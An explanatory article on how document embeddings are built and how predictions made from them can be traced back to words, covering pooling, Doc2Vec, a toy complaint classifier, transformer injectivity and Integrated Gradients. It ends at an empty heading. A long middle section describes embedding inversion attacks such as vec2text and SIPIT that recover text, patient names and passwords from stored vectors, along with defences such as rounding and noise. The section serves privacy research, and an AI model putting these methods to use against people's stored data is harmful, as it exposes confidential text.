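# Explaining models built on document embeddings: when a prediction can and cannot be traced back to words

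## How a document becomes one vector and what a token score means

A document embedding is a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, that represents a whole document. An encoder computes it from the text. A one-line complaint and a ten-page contract both become, say, 768 numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. Search systems compare these vectors to find relevant documents. Classifiers and regression models take them as input and return a label or a quantity. This setup is convenient and takes little compute because the large network runs once per document and a very small model can do the rest.

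The small model that makes the prediction receives only the document vector's coordinates, and a coordinate such as number 412 has no meaning that anyone could simply read off. Tracing a prediction to particular words therefore means going back through the encoder, which people cannot always do.

### From text to vector

Most current encoders are transformers, a type of neural network, and follow roughly the same steps. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds special markers, typically at the beginning and end. The network then looks up a vector for each token in a learned table. At this point the vector for "late" is the same regardless of the words around it.

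That changes in the layers that follow, each of which uses an operation called attention. Attention computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for every position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, turns the matches into weights, and uses those weights to add up the values. After one layer, the vector at "refund" contains some information from "late", and after twenty layers it contains information from much of the text. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, point out that the vectors leaving the last layer therefore no longer belong, strictly speaking, to the tokens at their positions. It would be a mistake to credit the word "refund" with everything that the final vector at its position contributes.

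There is still one vector per token, and the number of tokens varies from text to text. Pooling reduces them to one. The simplest way is to average:

e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

where hᵢ is the final vector at position i. Other encoders keep the vector at the first position, where a special marker sits, or the one at the last position, and throw the rest away. Google's EmbeddingGemma, which Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2025) describe in *EmbeddingGemma*, shows the whole route with real sizes. Its 24 layers produce 768 numbers per token. It averages these over the text, expands the average to 3,072 numbers with one linear map and brings it back to 768 with another. A complaint of 200 tokens goes in as a table of 200 rows and comes out as a single row.

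The choice of pooling depends partly on how attention works in the network. In BERT, an older but still common encoder, every position can draw on every other, so a marker at the front can collect information from the whole text. Many large language models are causal, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Only the last position can draw on the whole text, and *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) gives this as the reason causal models tend to use last-token pooling. Qwen3 Embedding uses last-token pooling.

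Nobody has settled which pooling method is best. *Sentence-BERT* (2019), which added a pooling step to BERT to get usable sentence vectors, made averaging its default. Schechter Vera and colleagues also got their best scores from averaging, ahead of a variant with learned attention weights. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) found little difference between the two main options, averaging and last-token pooling. Averaging had the higher F1 score (where 1 is perfect) on one dataset, 0.864 to 0.853, and last-token pooling on another, 0.866 to 0.851. A learned marker at the front failed badly in the same test, presumably because the first position in a causal model can't access the text after it. *ReverseEOL* (2026) got its best results from the last token, using prompts that push a language model to condense the text into one word.

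The choice of pooling strategy sometimes matters a lot. In *Scaling Multilingual Semantic Search in Uber Eats Delivery* (2026), using the vector at an end-of-text marker put the right result first for 18.1% of queries, compared with 3.0% for the vector of the last ordinary token and 2.1% for the average of the token vectors. The inputs were structured records full of separators and boilerplate, which the average mixed in with the useful fields. *PoolBench* (2026) lists 19 pooling strategies, so other choices may also produce unexpected differences.

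Pooling also affects which words can matter. In *LMK > CLS*, Doshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) found that in documents of more than 8,192 tokens, a marker at the front put most of its attention weight on the early part of the text. They attribute this to a common way of encoding position, under which the match between two positions tends to weaken with distance. Training on longer texts reduced the effect but did not remove it. Averaging doesn't favor the beginning, but it gives every position the same weight, so one decisive sentence can have little influence on the vector of a long document. If an encoder has either tendency, correct word scores for its predictions should reflect it.

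Many encoders then scale the vector to length one by dividing it by its own length. The usual reason, given in *One Model Is Enough* (2026), is that the dot product of two length-one vectors (multiply matching coordinates and add up) equals their cosine similarity, the standard measure of how closely two vectors point the same way. Scaling also makes the coordinates depend on each other, because a word that raises one coordinate before scaling changes the length, and so shifts the others too.

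### The head

What remains is the head, the model that turns the vector into a prediction. With F for the encoder, g for the head and x for the text, the whole thing is

prediction = g(F(x))

The head is often small. For classification with BERT, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) writes it as one matrix multiplication plus a constant, followed by a softmax, which converts the scores into probabilities. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) built a toxicity detector with a similar design. They ran 10,000 reader comments from news sites through two Qwen language models, kept the last token's vector (896 or 1,024 numbers), scaled it to length one and trained a logistic regression on these vectors. This head multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and flags the comment if the sum is positive. On unseen comments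 it reached a ROC-AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, where random guessing scores 0.5.

Training changed only the head of that detector and left the encoder frozen. Other systems train both together. This makes little difference to tracing a prediction back to words, since the model has the form g(F(x)) either way. It matters more whether the encoder F is still available when someone wants to explain the prediction.

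### Doc2Vec does it differently

Some document vectors don't come from a fixed chain of layers. Paragraph vectors, which Le and Mikolov (2014) introduced in *Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents*, are one example. Most practitioners know them as Doc2Vec, the name Narayanan (2019) uses in *Article Search Tool and Topic Classifier* when describing an article recommender built on them.

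During training, each document has its own vector, and each word has a vector shared by all documents. The procedure samples a short window of text, joins the document's vector to the vectors of the first few words in the window, and predicts the next word. In Le and Mikolov's sentiment experiments, seven words helped to predict the eighth. Gradient descent then adjusts all the vectors to improve the prediction. Over many windows, the document's vector comes to hold information that helps predict the document's words but is missing from the local context, such as the topic. A simpler variant drops the context words and predicts words from the document's vector alone.

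A new document has no vector yet, and no layer can compute one. Instead the procedure creates a fresh vector, holds the word vectors and the prediction weights fixed, and runs gradient descent on the new vector until it settles. In symbols, roughly,

F(x) = the vector d that minimises the error in predicting the words of x

A Doc2Vec vector can go into a logistic regression like any other embedding. In a transformer, the words are inputs to a calculation, so one can ask how the output changes when an input changes slightly. Doc2Vec instead uses the words as targets, adjusting the document vector to predict them until the fitting stops. There is no single forward pass to trace backwards, though in principle one could differentiate through every step of the optimisation. The vector may also depend on the starting point and on which windows the procedure sampled, so two runs on the same text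 may not produce exactly the same vector.

### What a token score is

Token attribution gives each input token one number that represents how much the token contributed to one output of the model.

A token score measures how much a word contributed to one output of the model. A classifier that sorts complaints into "billing" and "delivery" has two outputs, and the word "parcel" can raise one and lower the other, so a request for "the important words" is incomplete until someone picks the output. Measuring a contribution also requires a comparison. The contribution might be the difference in output between the document with the word and the document without it, or the word's share of the difference between the document and some blank text. These methods can give different numbers for the same word without either being wrong. If a classifier has learned to treat "regards" as a sign of a complaint,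 a correct attribution gives "regards" a high score even if the word is poor evidence, because the score describes only how the classifier computed its output for this document.

People want token scores for different reasons. An engineer debugging a model wants to know whether a prediction depends on the complaint itself or on a footer that appears in most complaints. Token scores could reveal artifacts like the separators in the Uber Eats records. An auditor wants to check someone else's system. A person affected by a decision may want a reason for it. In the European Union, people harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation, and that explanation can entitle them to a remedy (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*).

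These uses require different degrees of accuracy. The engineer can work with rough scores, because testing a hunch takes only a few minutes of editing the text and rerunning the model. A customer who is given a list of words as the reason for a refusal can't test it this way. Casper and colleagues cite a standard from NIST, the US standards institute, that requires an explanation to correctly reflect the reason for the output or the process behind it. A plausible list of words would not meet that standard if the model had reached its output some other way.

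### A toy complaint classifier

A very small example makes it possible to follow every number. Suppose a classifier scores customer messages, and a higher score means that the message looks more like a complaint. Document A is "the late refund". The encoder's table holds these vectors:

| Token | Vector |
|---|---|
| the | (1, −1) |
| late | (0, 4) |
| refund | (2, 0) |

The encoder averages them. The first coordinates add up to 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 and the second to −1 + 4 + 0 = 3, and division by three tokens gives

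F(A) = (1, 1)

The head has weights (1, 2), so

g(F(A)) = 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3

That is the entire forward pass. The toy model has no attention layers, no scaling to length one and no constant term in the head, and it ignores word order. Le and Mikolov criticized this kind of encoder for ignoring word order. In the sentiment comparison they report, averaged word vectors got 19.9% of positive-or-negative labels wrong, compared with 12.2% for paragraph vectors. The toy model would make a poor product, but its head receives only the vector (1, 1), which is the one feature that matters here.

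### Four levels of access

Whether someone can tell which of the three words produced the 3 depends on what information they have. In all four cases below, they have the head.

| Access | What is available besides the head | For document A |
|---|---|---|
| Open encoder | The text and a differentiable encoder | "the late refund", the three token vectors, the averaging rule |
| Closed encoder | The text and an encoder that answers requests | "the late refund", plus a vector for any other text one sends |
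| Vector with text | The text and its stored vector | "the late refund" and (1, 1) |
| Vector alone | The stored vector | (1, 1) |

With an open encoder and a differentiable head, one can trace the calculation from the prediction back to the token vectors. Integrated Gradients needs this access because it adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the document. EmbeddingGemma with a logistic regression on top would provide it, since Google has released the model.

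Most commercial embedding services offer a closed encoder. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) obtained vectors from Google, Mistral and OpenAI through such services, which take in text and return 768, 1,024 or 3,072 numbers, but no gradient. One can still test how words affect the prediction by sending "the refund" and seeing how the prediction differs, though this takes extra requests.

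A dispute in the literature on AI audits parallels this difference. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access, the ability to send inputs and observe outputs, is the least an auditor should have, because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system and works for any type of model. Earlier that year, Casper and colleagues had argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because explanations from black-box methods are often unreliable and the auditor cannot study the parts of a system separately. The second objection applies only partly to embedding models, because the user of a closed encoder can still inspect the vector and the head. Both sides assume that the auditor can run the system on new inputs, which someone with a stored vector and no encoder cannot do.

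It is easy to end up with stored vectors but no encoder, because storing vectors is the normal way to save money. *Large Language Models, Encoder Architectures and Hybrid Approaches for Patent Classification* (2026) embedded its patent category definitions once and reused the vectors for every patent. That project ran its encoder, E5, on local machines and could use it again. A colleague who inherits only the file of vectors needs to know which encoder made them and how it was used. E5 requires the prefix "query: " or "passage: " before the text, and the project cut texts off at 512 tokens, averaged the last layer and scaled the result to length one. With these details, the colleague can embed a text again and compare the result with the stored vector. If they match, the colleague has a working encoder for the stored vectors. Words beyond the cut-off never reached the encoder, so they cannot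 have contributed anything.

If the encoder is really gone, the text and the vector are not enough to connect "late" to either coordinate of (1, 1). One can still calculate how much each coordinate added to the 3. That is also possible with the vector alone, but then there are no words to score.

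## Whether the text can be recovered from its vector

People often call embeddings non-invertible, but they can mean different things. Some mean that two texts sometimes get the same vector, so the vector alone can't show which text went in. Others mean that every text has its own vector but nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from it, or only that the recovered text contains mistakes. These claims are fairly independent. An encoder that never gives two texts the same vector can still be impractical to reverse, and most texts can sometimes be recovered nearly word for word even if a few share a vector.

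### Two documents, one vector

The toy complaint classifier produces shared vectors very easily. Document A, "the late refund", had the vector (1, 1). Document B is "a slow reply", and the encoder's table holds these vectors for its words:

| Token | Vector |
|---|---|
| a | (0, 0) |
| slow | (0, 3) |
| reply | (3, 0) |

The sum is (3, 3), and dividing by the number of tokens, three, gives (1, 1) again. The head returns 3 for both documents. No method can recover from (1, 1) alone whether the customer wrote about a late refund or a slow reply, because both texts produce that vector.

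The toy encoder also ignores word order, so "refund the late" gets (1, 1) too. An encoder that ignores word order would give "the customer sued the company" and "the company sued the customer" the same vector.

Documents A and B share a vector only because of the particular numbers in the table. If the vector for "late" were (0, 4.1) instead of (0, 4), their vectors would differ. "The late refund" and "refund the late" share a vector whatever numbers are in the table, because a sum is the same in any order. The main theorem about transformers depends on this distinction between vectors that match because of particular numbers and vectors that match because of the model's design.

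### Why causal language models almost never do this

A function that never gives two different inputs the same output is injective. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that decoder-only transformers, the causal design behind most large language models, almost surely have this property. Fix a vocabulary and a maximum text length, draw the starting parameters at random from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, and train for any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one,

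r(s) ≠ r(s′) for every two different texts s and s′

where r is the final vector at the last position.

The proof holds the texts fixed and varies the parameters. For two texts, let

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

where θ stands for all the parameters of the network. This is zero exactly when the two texts share a vector. The standard components of a transformer are real-analytic functions of the parameters, which roughly means that near any point a power series describes them exactly. Sums, products and chains of such functions are real-analytic too, so h is as well. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, like a thin curve on a sheet of paper. So two texts share a vector either for every possible setting of the parameters, like "refund the late" in the toy model, or for almost none, like document B.

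One setting that gives the two texts different vectors is then enough to rule out "every". If the texts differ in their last token or in length, such a setting can switch off most of the network, so that the last vector is just the token's table entry plus a vector for its position. If they differ only earlier, it can make the last position in an attention head attend almost entirely to the first mismatch. There are finitely many texts up to the maximum length, so the settings where any pair shares a vector have no volume even when combined, and a random start misses them.

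The probability that the parameters are in the exceptional set remains zero after any number of training steps. Nikolaou and colleagues show this by proving that a gradient step is a real-analytic map and that, except on a set of measure zero, it can't flatten a region of parameter space that has volume into one that has none. The same argument covers training on small batches.

The assumptions leave out a lot of real practice. Von Strauss (2025), who extends the result to every layer in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, points out that it concerns idealised training with real numbers. The analysis does not cover clipping of gradients or weights, low-precision updates or, formally, networks with the common ReLU activation, which has a kink at zero. Nikolaou and colleagues write that injectivity is guaranteed in practical training pipelines, which is a stronger claim than their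 proof supports. One can also build a counterexample by hand, for instance by giving two vocabulary entries the same vector.

On a real computer, the mapping from text to vector can't be strictly injective for long documents, because some token sequences must share a vector. A vector of 768 numbers at 32 bits each takes up 24,576 bits, and specifying one token from a vocabulary of 30,000 takes just under 15 bits. Beyond about 1,650 tokens, there are therefore more possible sequences than possible vectors. Nearly all of these sequences would be gibberish, so this matters little in practice.

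The theorem also doesn't establish how far apart two vectors will be, so the experiments are useful. Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, web pages and code, and compared the last-position vectors of all pairs, about 5 billion of them. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart. They then took the ten texts with the closest vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting vectors, more than 343 billion pairs per model. Again they found no collisions. They tested a tiny part of all possible texts, but they chose the second test to be hard, and a collision would have been likely to show up there if one existed.

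### Going back when every position is available

Knowing that each text has its own vector doesn't provide a way to find the text from that vector. Trying every 20-token text from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would mean testing roughly 10⁹⁴ candidates.

Nikolaou and colleagues avoid this search with an algorithm called SIPIT, which uses the hidden states (the vectors inside the network) at all positions of one layer. In a causal model, later tokens can't affect earlier states, so SIPIT can recover the text one token at a time, starting from the first. At each position, it tries tokens until one reproduces the observed state. For example, once it has recovered "the late", it tries third tokens until "refund" gives the right state. For 20 tokens this takes at most about a million trials instead of 10⁹⁴, and SIPIT uses gradients to try likely tokens first.

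SIPIT exactly recovered all 100 20-token GPT-2 prompts, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tested a variant that searches for a continuous vector at each position and picks a real token only at the end. It recovered between 66.9% and 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly, depending mostly on how many candidate tokens it checked. The errors were mainly on common function words, whose vectors lie close together. In their comparison, the released SIPIT code recovered all 100 prompts and was at least 27 times faster.

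These results don't carry over to document embeddings, because pooling leaves only one vector to work from. Nikolaou and colleagues say that the text can in principle be recovered exactly from the final vector alone, but that an efficient algorithm is not trivial and remains future work. In theory, then, such an embedding almost certainly corresponds to only one text, but the theory provides no practical way to find it.

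### Averaged, bidirectional and rounded vectors

Encoders with last-token pooling, like Qwen3 Embedding, are the closest to what the theorem covers. But they usually get extra training that pulls the vectors of similar texts together, whereas Nikolaou and colleagues assume the ordinary next-token objective. This gap is probably not serious, because von Strauss's version of the theorem allows any sufficiently smooth objective. Scaling vectors to length one creates another small gap, because it merges vectors that point in the same direction.

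Averaging is a bigger change. Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues (2025), in *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks*, say that because encoders pool token vectors, the mapping from text to vector isn't one-to-one. That would follow if the table of token vectors could contain any numbers, since many tables have the same average. But an encoder only produces tables that come from actual texts, and it's possible that no two of those have exactly the same average.

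The argument from real-analytic functions seems likely to extend to this case. An average of real-analytic functions is real-analytic, so any two texts still share a vector for every setting of the parameters or for almost none. Attention and position information also make the vector for "late" depend on the words around it, so reordering the words can change the average. The proof would still need, for each pair of texts, a setting that gives them different vectors, and neither Nikolaou and colleagues nor von Strauss provides one for averages. The theorem also doesn't cover bidirectional encoders such as BERT, although no step of the proof obviously fails for them. SIPIT clearly does fail for BERT, because the state at the first position already depends on the last word, so tokens can't be checked from left to right.

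In *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?*, Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer (2026) ran DNA sequences of 100 nucleotides through three transformer-type or related models trained on genomes and averaged the resulting token vectors. Among 2,000 sequences, no two had the same average, which shows that averaging doesn't routinely produce duplicates. But the test covered only about 2 million pairs, while there are about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of that length. The paper acknowledges that the test doesn't prove different sequences always have different averages.

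Near-duplicates may be more of a practical concern. An average records where the token vectors are centred but not how they spread around that centre. Documents A and B have the same centre, although the second coordinate runs from −1 to 4 in A and only from 0 to 3 in B. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measure how often real encoders lose this kind of difference. For two texts they compute

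collapse = (1 − d₁) × d₂

where d₁ is the distance between the two averages and d₂ the distance between the two spreads, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is close to 1 when the averages agree but the spreads differ greatly. It is 0 when the averages are as far apart as possible or the spreads are the same.

They averaged this measure over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts:

| Model | Average collapse |
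|---|---|
| BERT, before training as an embedding model | 0.396 |
| E5-base, built on BERT | 0.029 |
| GTE-base, built on BERT | 0.018 |
| MiniLM, before training as an embedding model | 0.242 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2, built on MiniLM | 0.313 |

Hara and colleagues found that training for embeddings reduced the collapse in most of the encoders they tested, sometimes to almost nothing. They attribute this to token vectors bunching together within each text, so that averaging them loses little spread. Training made the collapse worse in the popular all-MiniLM-L12-v2, so it isn't safe to assume that averaging is harmless in every modern encoder. A low collapse value also doesn't mean that the text is easy to recover, because the measure compares overall spread, and two texts that differ only in a name could have almost the same average and almost the same spread.

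Rounding can create exact duplicates, depending on what is rounded. Nikolaou and colleagues stored the weights of several models at 8-bit and 4-bit precision and found no collisions. This makes sense, because a model with rounded weights is just another setting of the parameters and still produces finely graded vectors. Von Strauss instead rounded the values that the layers pass on, and found no collisions at 8 bits but a few at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Von Strauss's results are the better guide to a database that compresses its stored vectors, because such a database rounds the vectors themselves. At 8 bits per coordinate, the counting limit above falls from about 1,650 tokens to about 410.

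### Guess, embed and correct

Attackers and privacy researchers have mostly worked without an exact algorithm for recovering text. Early attacks on sentence embeddings recovered only an unordered set of words. A later method, GEIA, trained a GPT-2 model to write a whole sentence from the vector. The output tended to be coherent and on the right subject, but was not necessarily the original sentence. Tragoudaras and colleagues reproduced GEIA's results to within about 1 to 2%.

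The method that changed people's expectations was vec2text, which Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. They treat inversion as a search for the text whose vector points most nearly in the same direction as the stored vector e:

x̂ = the text x that maximises cos(F(x), e)

Nobody can try every text, so vec2text starts from a good guess and improves it:

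1. A language model called the inverter, trained on millions of texts and their vectors, writes a first guess from e.
2. The attacker sends the guess to the encoder and gets its vector ê.
3. A second model, the corrector, takes e, ê, the difference e − ê and the words of the guess, and writes a new guess.
4. The attacker embeds the new guess and repeats the correction, up to 50 times in the largest runs.

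A stronger version keeps several guesses in each round and continues with those whose vectors are closest to e. The method works with a closed encoder because it doesn't need gradients, but it requires many requests to build the training set and check guesses.

The correction loop greatly improves recovery. For the GTR-base encoder and texts of 32 tokens, the inverter alone recovered none exactly. Fifty rounds of correction raised this to 40.6%, and keeping several guesses raised it to 92.0%. For OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the best version recovered 60.9% of texts of about 32 tokens but only 8.0% of texts of about 81.

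Morris and colleagues also tested Vec2text on the openings of hospital notes to which others had added fake names. It recovered 89% of the full names but reproduced only 26% of the notes exactly. In one note, it changed "Arntson" to "Arpson" but kept much of the surrounding medical wording. This counts as a failure under exact-match scoring, but the patient's doctor would probably recognise the note.

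These are 2023 results. For newer commercial encoders, the most useful numbers come from Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* They trained vec2text for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, Mistral's mistral-embed and GTR-base, and tested it on 800 texts in each of five categories. All the texts had 60 to 80 characters, about the length of a short question. The attack used at most five corrections and kept one guess at a time. The table gives the percentage of texts that came back exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces:

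| Kind of text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrased general instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short code snippets | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

A version of the attack that takes fairly few resources recovered nearly half of one kind of text from a commercial encoder's vectors. It's less clear how much of that came from the vectors themselves, because many of the health questions follow patterns like "What are the symptoms of...", which a language model may complete correctly with only a little information from the vector. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure this by running the attack with a missing or shuffled vector, and they trained each model only once. The health texts were also questions about health, not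 patient records.

GTR-base has the lowest figures here, although it is the encoder behind the well-known 92% result. The texts, training data, and numbers of corrections and guesses all differ, so this comparison is weak evidence about the encoder. It does show how much an inversion rate depends on the attack, since a low rate may only mean that the attacker stopped early.

### What makes inversion harder

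Longer texts are much harder to recover. In tests by Morris and colleagues on other collections, vec2text scored 95.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences with a maximum of 100, for questions averaging 16 tokens. It scored 59.6 for passages of about 72 tokens and 14.5 for news articles cut to 128 tokens. The collections also differed in subject, so length may not account for the whole drop. Kreuer and colleagues found a similar decline in DNA, where the effect of length is easier to isolate. For one model, the similarity between the true and reconstructed sequences fell from 0.98 at 10 nucleotides to 0.68 at 100. This is roughly what one would expect, because the vector stays the same size as the text grows.

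Recovery also depends on the texts the attacker trained on. Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reran the original vec2text experiments. In two settings they got 94.0% and 8.1% exact matches, compared with 92.0% and 8.0% for Morris and colleagues. They couldn't confirm the 60.9% for ada-002 because the model trained for 32-token texts was not available. The available model, trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, got 4.8%. Each inverter worked best on texts of about the length it was trained on. Scores were also well below the originals on several collections from other subjects. The central result holds up, but for an attacker who has trained on texts very similar to the target.

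Text doesn't have to be meaningful to be recovered. The same 128-token model recovered 36% of easy passwords and 4% of hard ones, so embeddings keep more than the general sense of a text.

Seputis and colleagues also rounded the vectors to 8 bits. On one collection, the BLEU score fell from 59.1 to 19.0, while search quality stayed the same. At the same precision, von Strauss found no two texts with the same vector, though in different models. Together, these results suggest that rounding can make a text much harder to recover well before it makes recovery impossible.

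Adding random noise to the vectors has a similar effect on vec2text, but it may protect less well against inverters designed for noisy vectors. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes one such attack, which raised the overlap between recovered and true tokens from 0.58 to 0.77, out of a maximum of 1.

### Recovering the meaning without training for the encoder

Vec2text needs a new pair of models for every encoder. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents ZSinvert, which doesn't. A language model proposes possible next words, the encoder embeds each extended text, and the search keeps the extensions whose vectors are closest to the target. The search then looks for paraphrases of the best result whose vectors are even closer. A separate model, trained once on a different encoder's vectors, combines several attempts into one text.

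On 32-token passages, ZSinvert reached a token F1 score of 50 to 60 out of 100, far below vec2text at its best. This score measures how well the recovered and original tokens overlap, regardless of order. On company emails, ZSinvert produced garbled sentences that still contained details such as a place name or news of a promotion. Over 80% of the reconstructions leaked some information about the email, according to a language model used as a judge. This test is lenient because it counts any information as a leak, but it may be the right test for someone worried about confidentiality.

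For GTR, the final correction step made the words more accurate, raising the token score from 32 to 54, but lowered the cosine similarity to the target vector from 0.94 to 0.87. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* found an even larger gap between the two measures for ZSinvert on noisy vectors. ZSinvert's texts reached cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.96 but shared so few phrases with the originals that their BLEU score was only about 0.01 on a scale up to 1. A high cosine similarity is therefore not good evidence that an inverter has found the original wording.

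Newer methods reduce what the attacker needs. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, which learns a linear map from the target's vectors to those of the attacker's own encoder, and Zero2Text, which needs no leaked examples and adjusts a similar map as it guesses the text. But all the reconstruction attacks in that overview require either access to the encoder or a set of texts paired with their vectors. Someone who has only a file of vectors from an unknown encoder that is no longer available has neither, so none of these methods would help.

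### A recovered text is not yet an explanation

Even if an inverter perfectly recovered "the late refund" from (1, 1), the owner of the stored vector would not know whether "late" or "refund" did more to raise the score to 3. That depends on how the encoder turns each word into coordinates, and an inverter returns only text. The owner would have to run the encoder on the recovered text to find out, and someone who had kept the original text could do the same without an inverter.

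An imperfect inverter could be misleading. Given (1, 1), it might just as well return "a slow reply", which has the same vector and score as the customer's message. Scores for "slow" and "reply" would then explain a prediction about a message the customer never sent. Someone who has document A and the toy encoder can work out what "late" contributed to the score of 3, even though document B has the same vector.

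## Computing token scores when the encoder is part of the model

Pooling reduces 200 token vectors to one, so someone who has only that vector can't tell how each word contributed. With access to the encoder, they can measure how the prediction responds to each word without undoing the pooling.

Token scores can come from the gradient, the rate at which an output changes when an input changes slightly. If a document vector is the average of n token vectors, a small change in one of them changes the average by 1/n of that amount. PyTorch, the library that runs many current encoders, records each step of the forward pass and can then compute gradients backwards, from the prediction to the document vector, through the average to every final token vector, and through the attention layers to the vectors from the encoder's table. With last-token pooling, the head depends directly on only one final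 vector, but attention connects that position to the earlier ones, so the gradient reaches those words too.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues introduced Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods for PyTorch, in *Captum* (2020). One of the library's tutorials explains a film-review classifier whose filters each produce a value for every short stretch of the review. The model keeps only each filter's largest value, which discards more information than averaging would, but the attribution method still gives every word a score.

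### Integrated Gradients

The gradient at the document itself is often a poor score, because the output may have levelled off there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x would get no credit even though the output depends only on x. A classifier that is almost certain can have the same problem.

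Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the input. Let f be the whole model from token vectors to output, v the token vectors of the document and b the baseline vectors. The score of coordinate j of token i is

sᵢⱼ = (vᵢⱼ − bᵢⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂vᵢⱼ (b + α(v − b)) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the document. The token's score sᵢ is the sum over its coordinates. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average is 1/2, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

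This is no accident. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness:

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = f(v) − f(b)

A small step along the path changes the output by the gradient times the step, and these changes add up to the total change. This requires the function to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, as the usual components of neural networks are. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness makes the size and sign of a score meaningful. A score of 0.8 accounts for 0.8 units of the difference in output between the baseline and the document.

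Completeness doesn't determine how to divide that difference among the words. Any smooth path from the baseline to the document gives complete scores, but different paths can give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs that play the same role and have the same values. Methods that average over several paths can also have this property. For the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero for both, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while a method based on Shapley values, which average over every order of adding the inputs, gives each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

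Later work has found several other sets of conditions that single out the straight-line path. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accepts that these results strengthen the case for Integrated Gradients but notes that each one fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. So the choice of method remains partly a convention. Tests of faithfulness also show that even complete scores can support only limited conclusions about a model.

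### The scores for document A

The toy complaint classifier averages three token vectors and applies the weights (1, 2). The gradient with respect to each token vector is therefore the same everywhere:

(1/3, 2/3)

Since it doesn't change along the path, no integration is necessary. With a baseline of zero vectors, each score is just the token's vector times this gradient:

- the: 1 × 1/3 + (−1) × 2/3 = −1/3
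- late: 0 × 1/3 + 4 × 2/3 = 8/3
- refund: 2 × 1/3 + 0 × 2/3 = 2/3

The token scores sum to 3, the model's output for the document, because the output for the baseline is 0. Most of the 3 comes from "late", and "the" lowers the output slightly.

Document B, "a slow reply", has the same vector and output, but its scores are 0 for "a", 2 for "slow" and 1 for "reply". The calculation starts from the text, so documents with the same vector can have different scores.

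### Choosing a baseline

A zero vector is a natural baseline in the toy model, but in a real encoder it isn't the vector of any actual word. Sundararajan and colleagues still recommend it for text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector represents a completely unimportant word. This is plausible, but the tendency may be weaker in some encoders than in others.

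The usual alternative is padding, the filler token that tokenizers add to bring texts to the same length. Suppose the toy encoder has a padding token with the vector (0, 1). Three of these average to (0, 1), which the head scores as 2. The tokens of document A now get credit only for the difference between their own vectors and the padding vector:

| Token | Zero baseline | Padding baseline |
|---|---|---|
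| the | −1/3 | −1 |
| late | 8/3 | 2 |
| refund | 2/3 | 0 |
| Sum | 3 | 1 |

Both columns are correct, because "refund" raises the output compared with nothing but not compared with padding. A reader who sees only the second column might conclude that the model ignores the word, but the model treats the padding token as an equally strong sign of a complaint.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the baseline's output is close to zero, so that the scores divide up the model's output itself and readers can mostly ignore the baseline. They add that the baseline should also contain no signal. A long, cheerful thank-you note might get a complaint score near zero, but if it were the baseline, the scores would reflect the contents of the note as well as those of the complaint. If the head has a constant term, it appears in both the baseline's output and the document's, so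 it cancels out and no word gets credit for it.

### Setting it up in Captum

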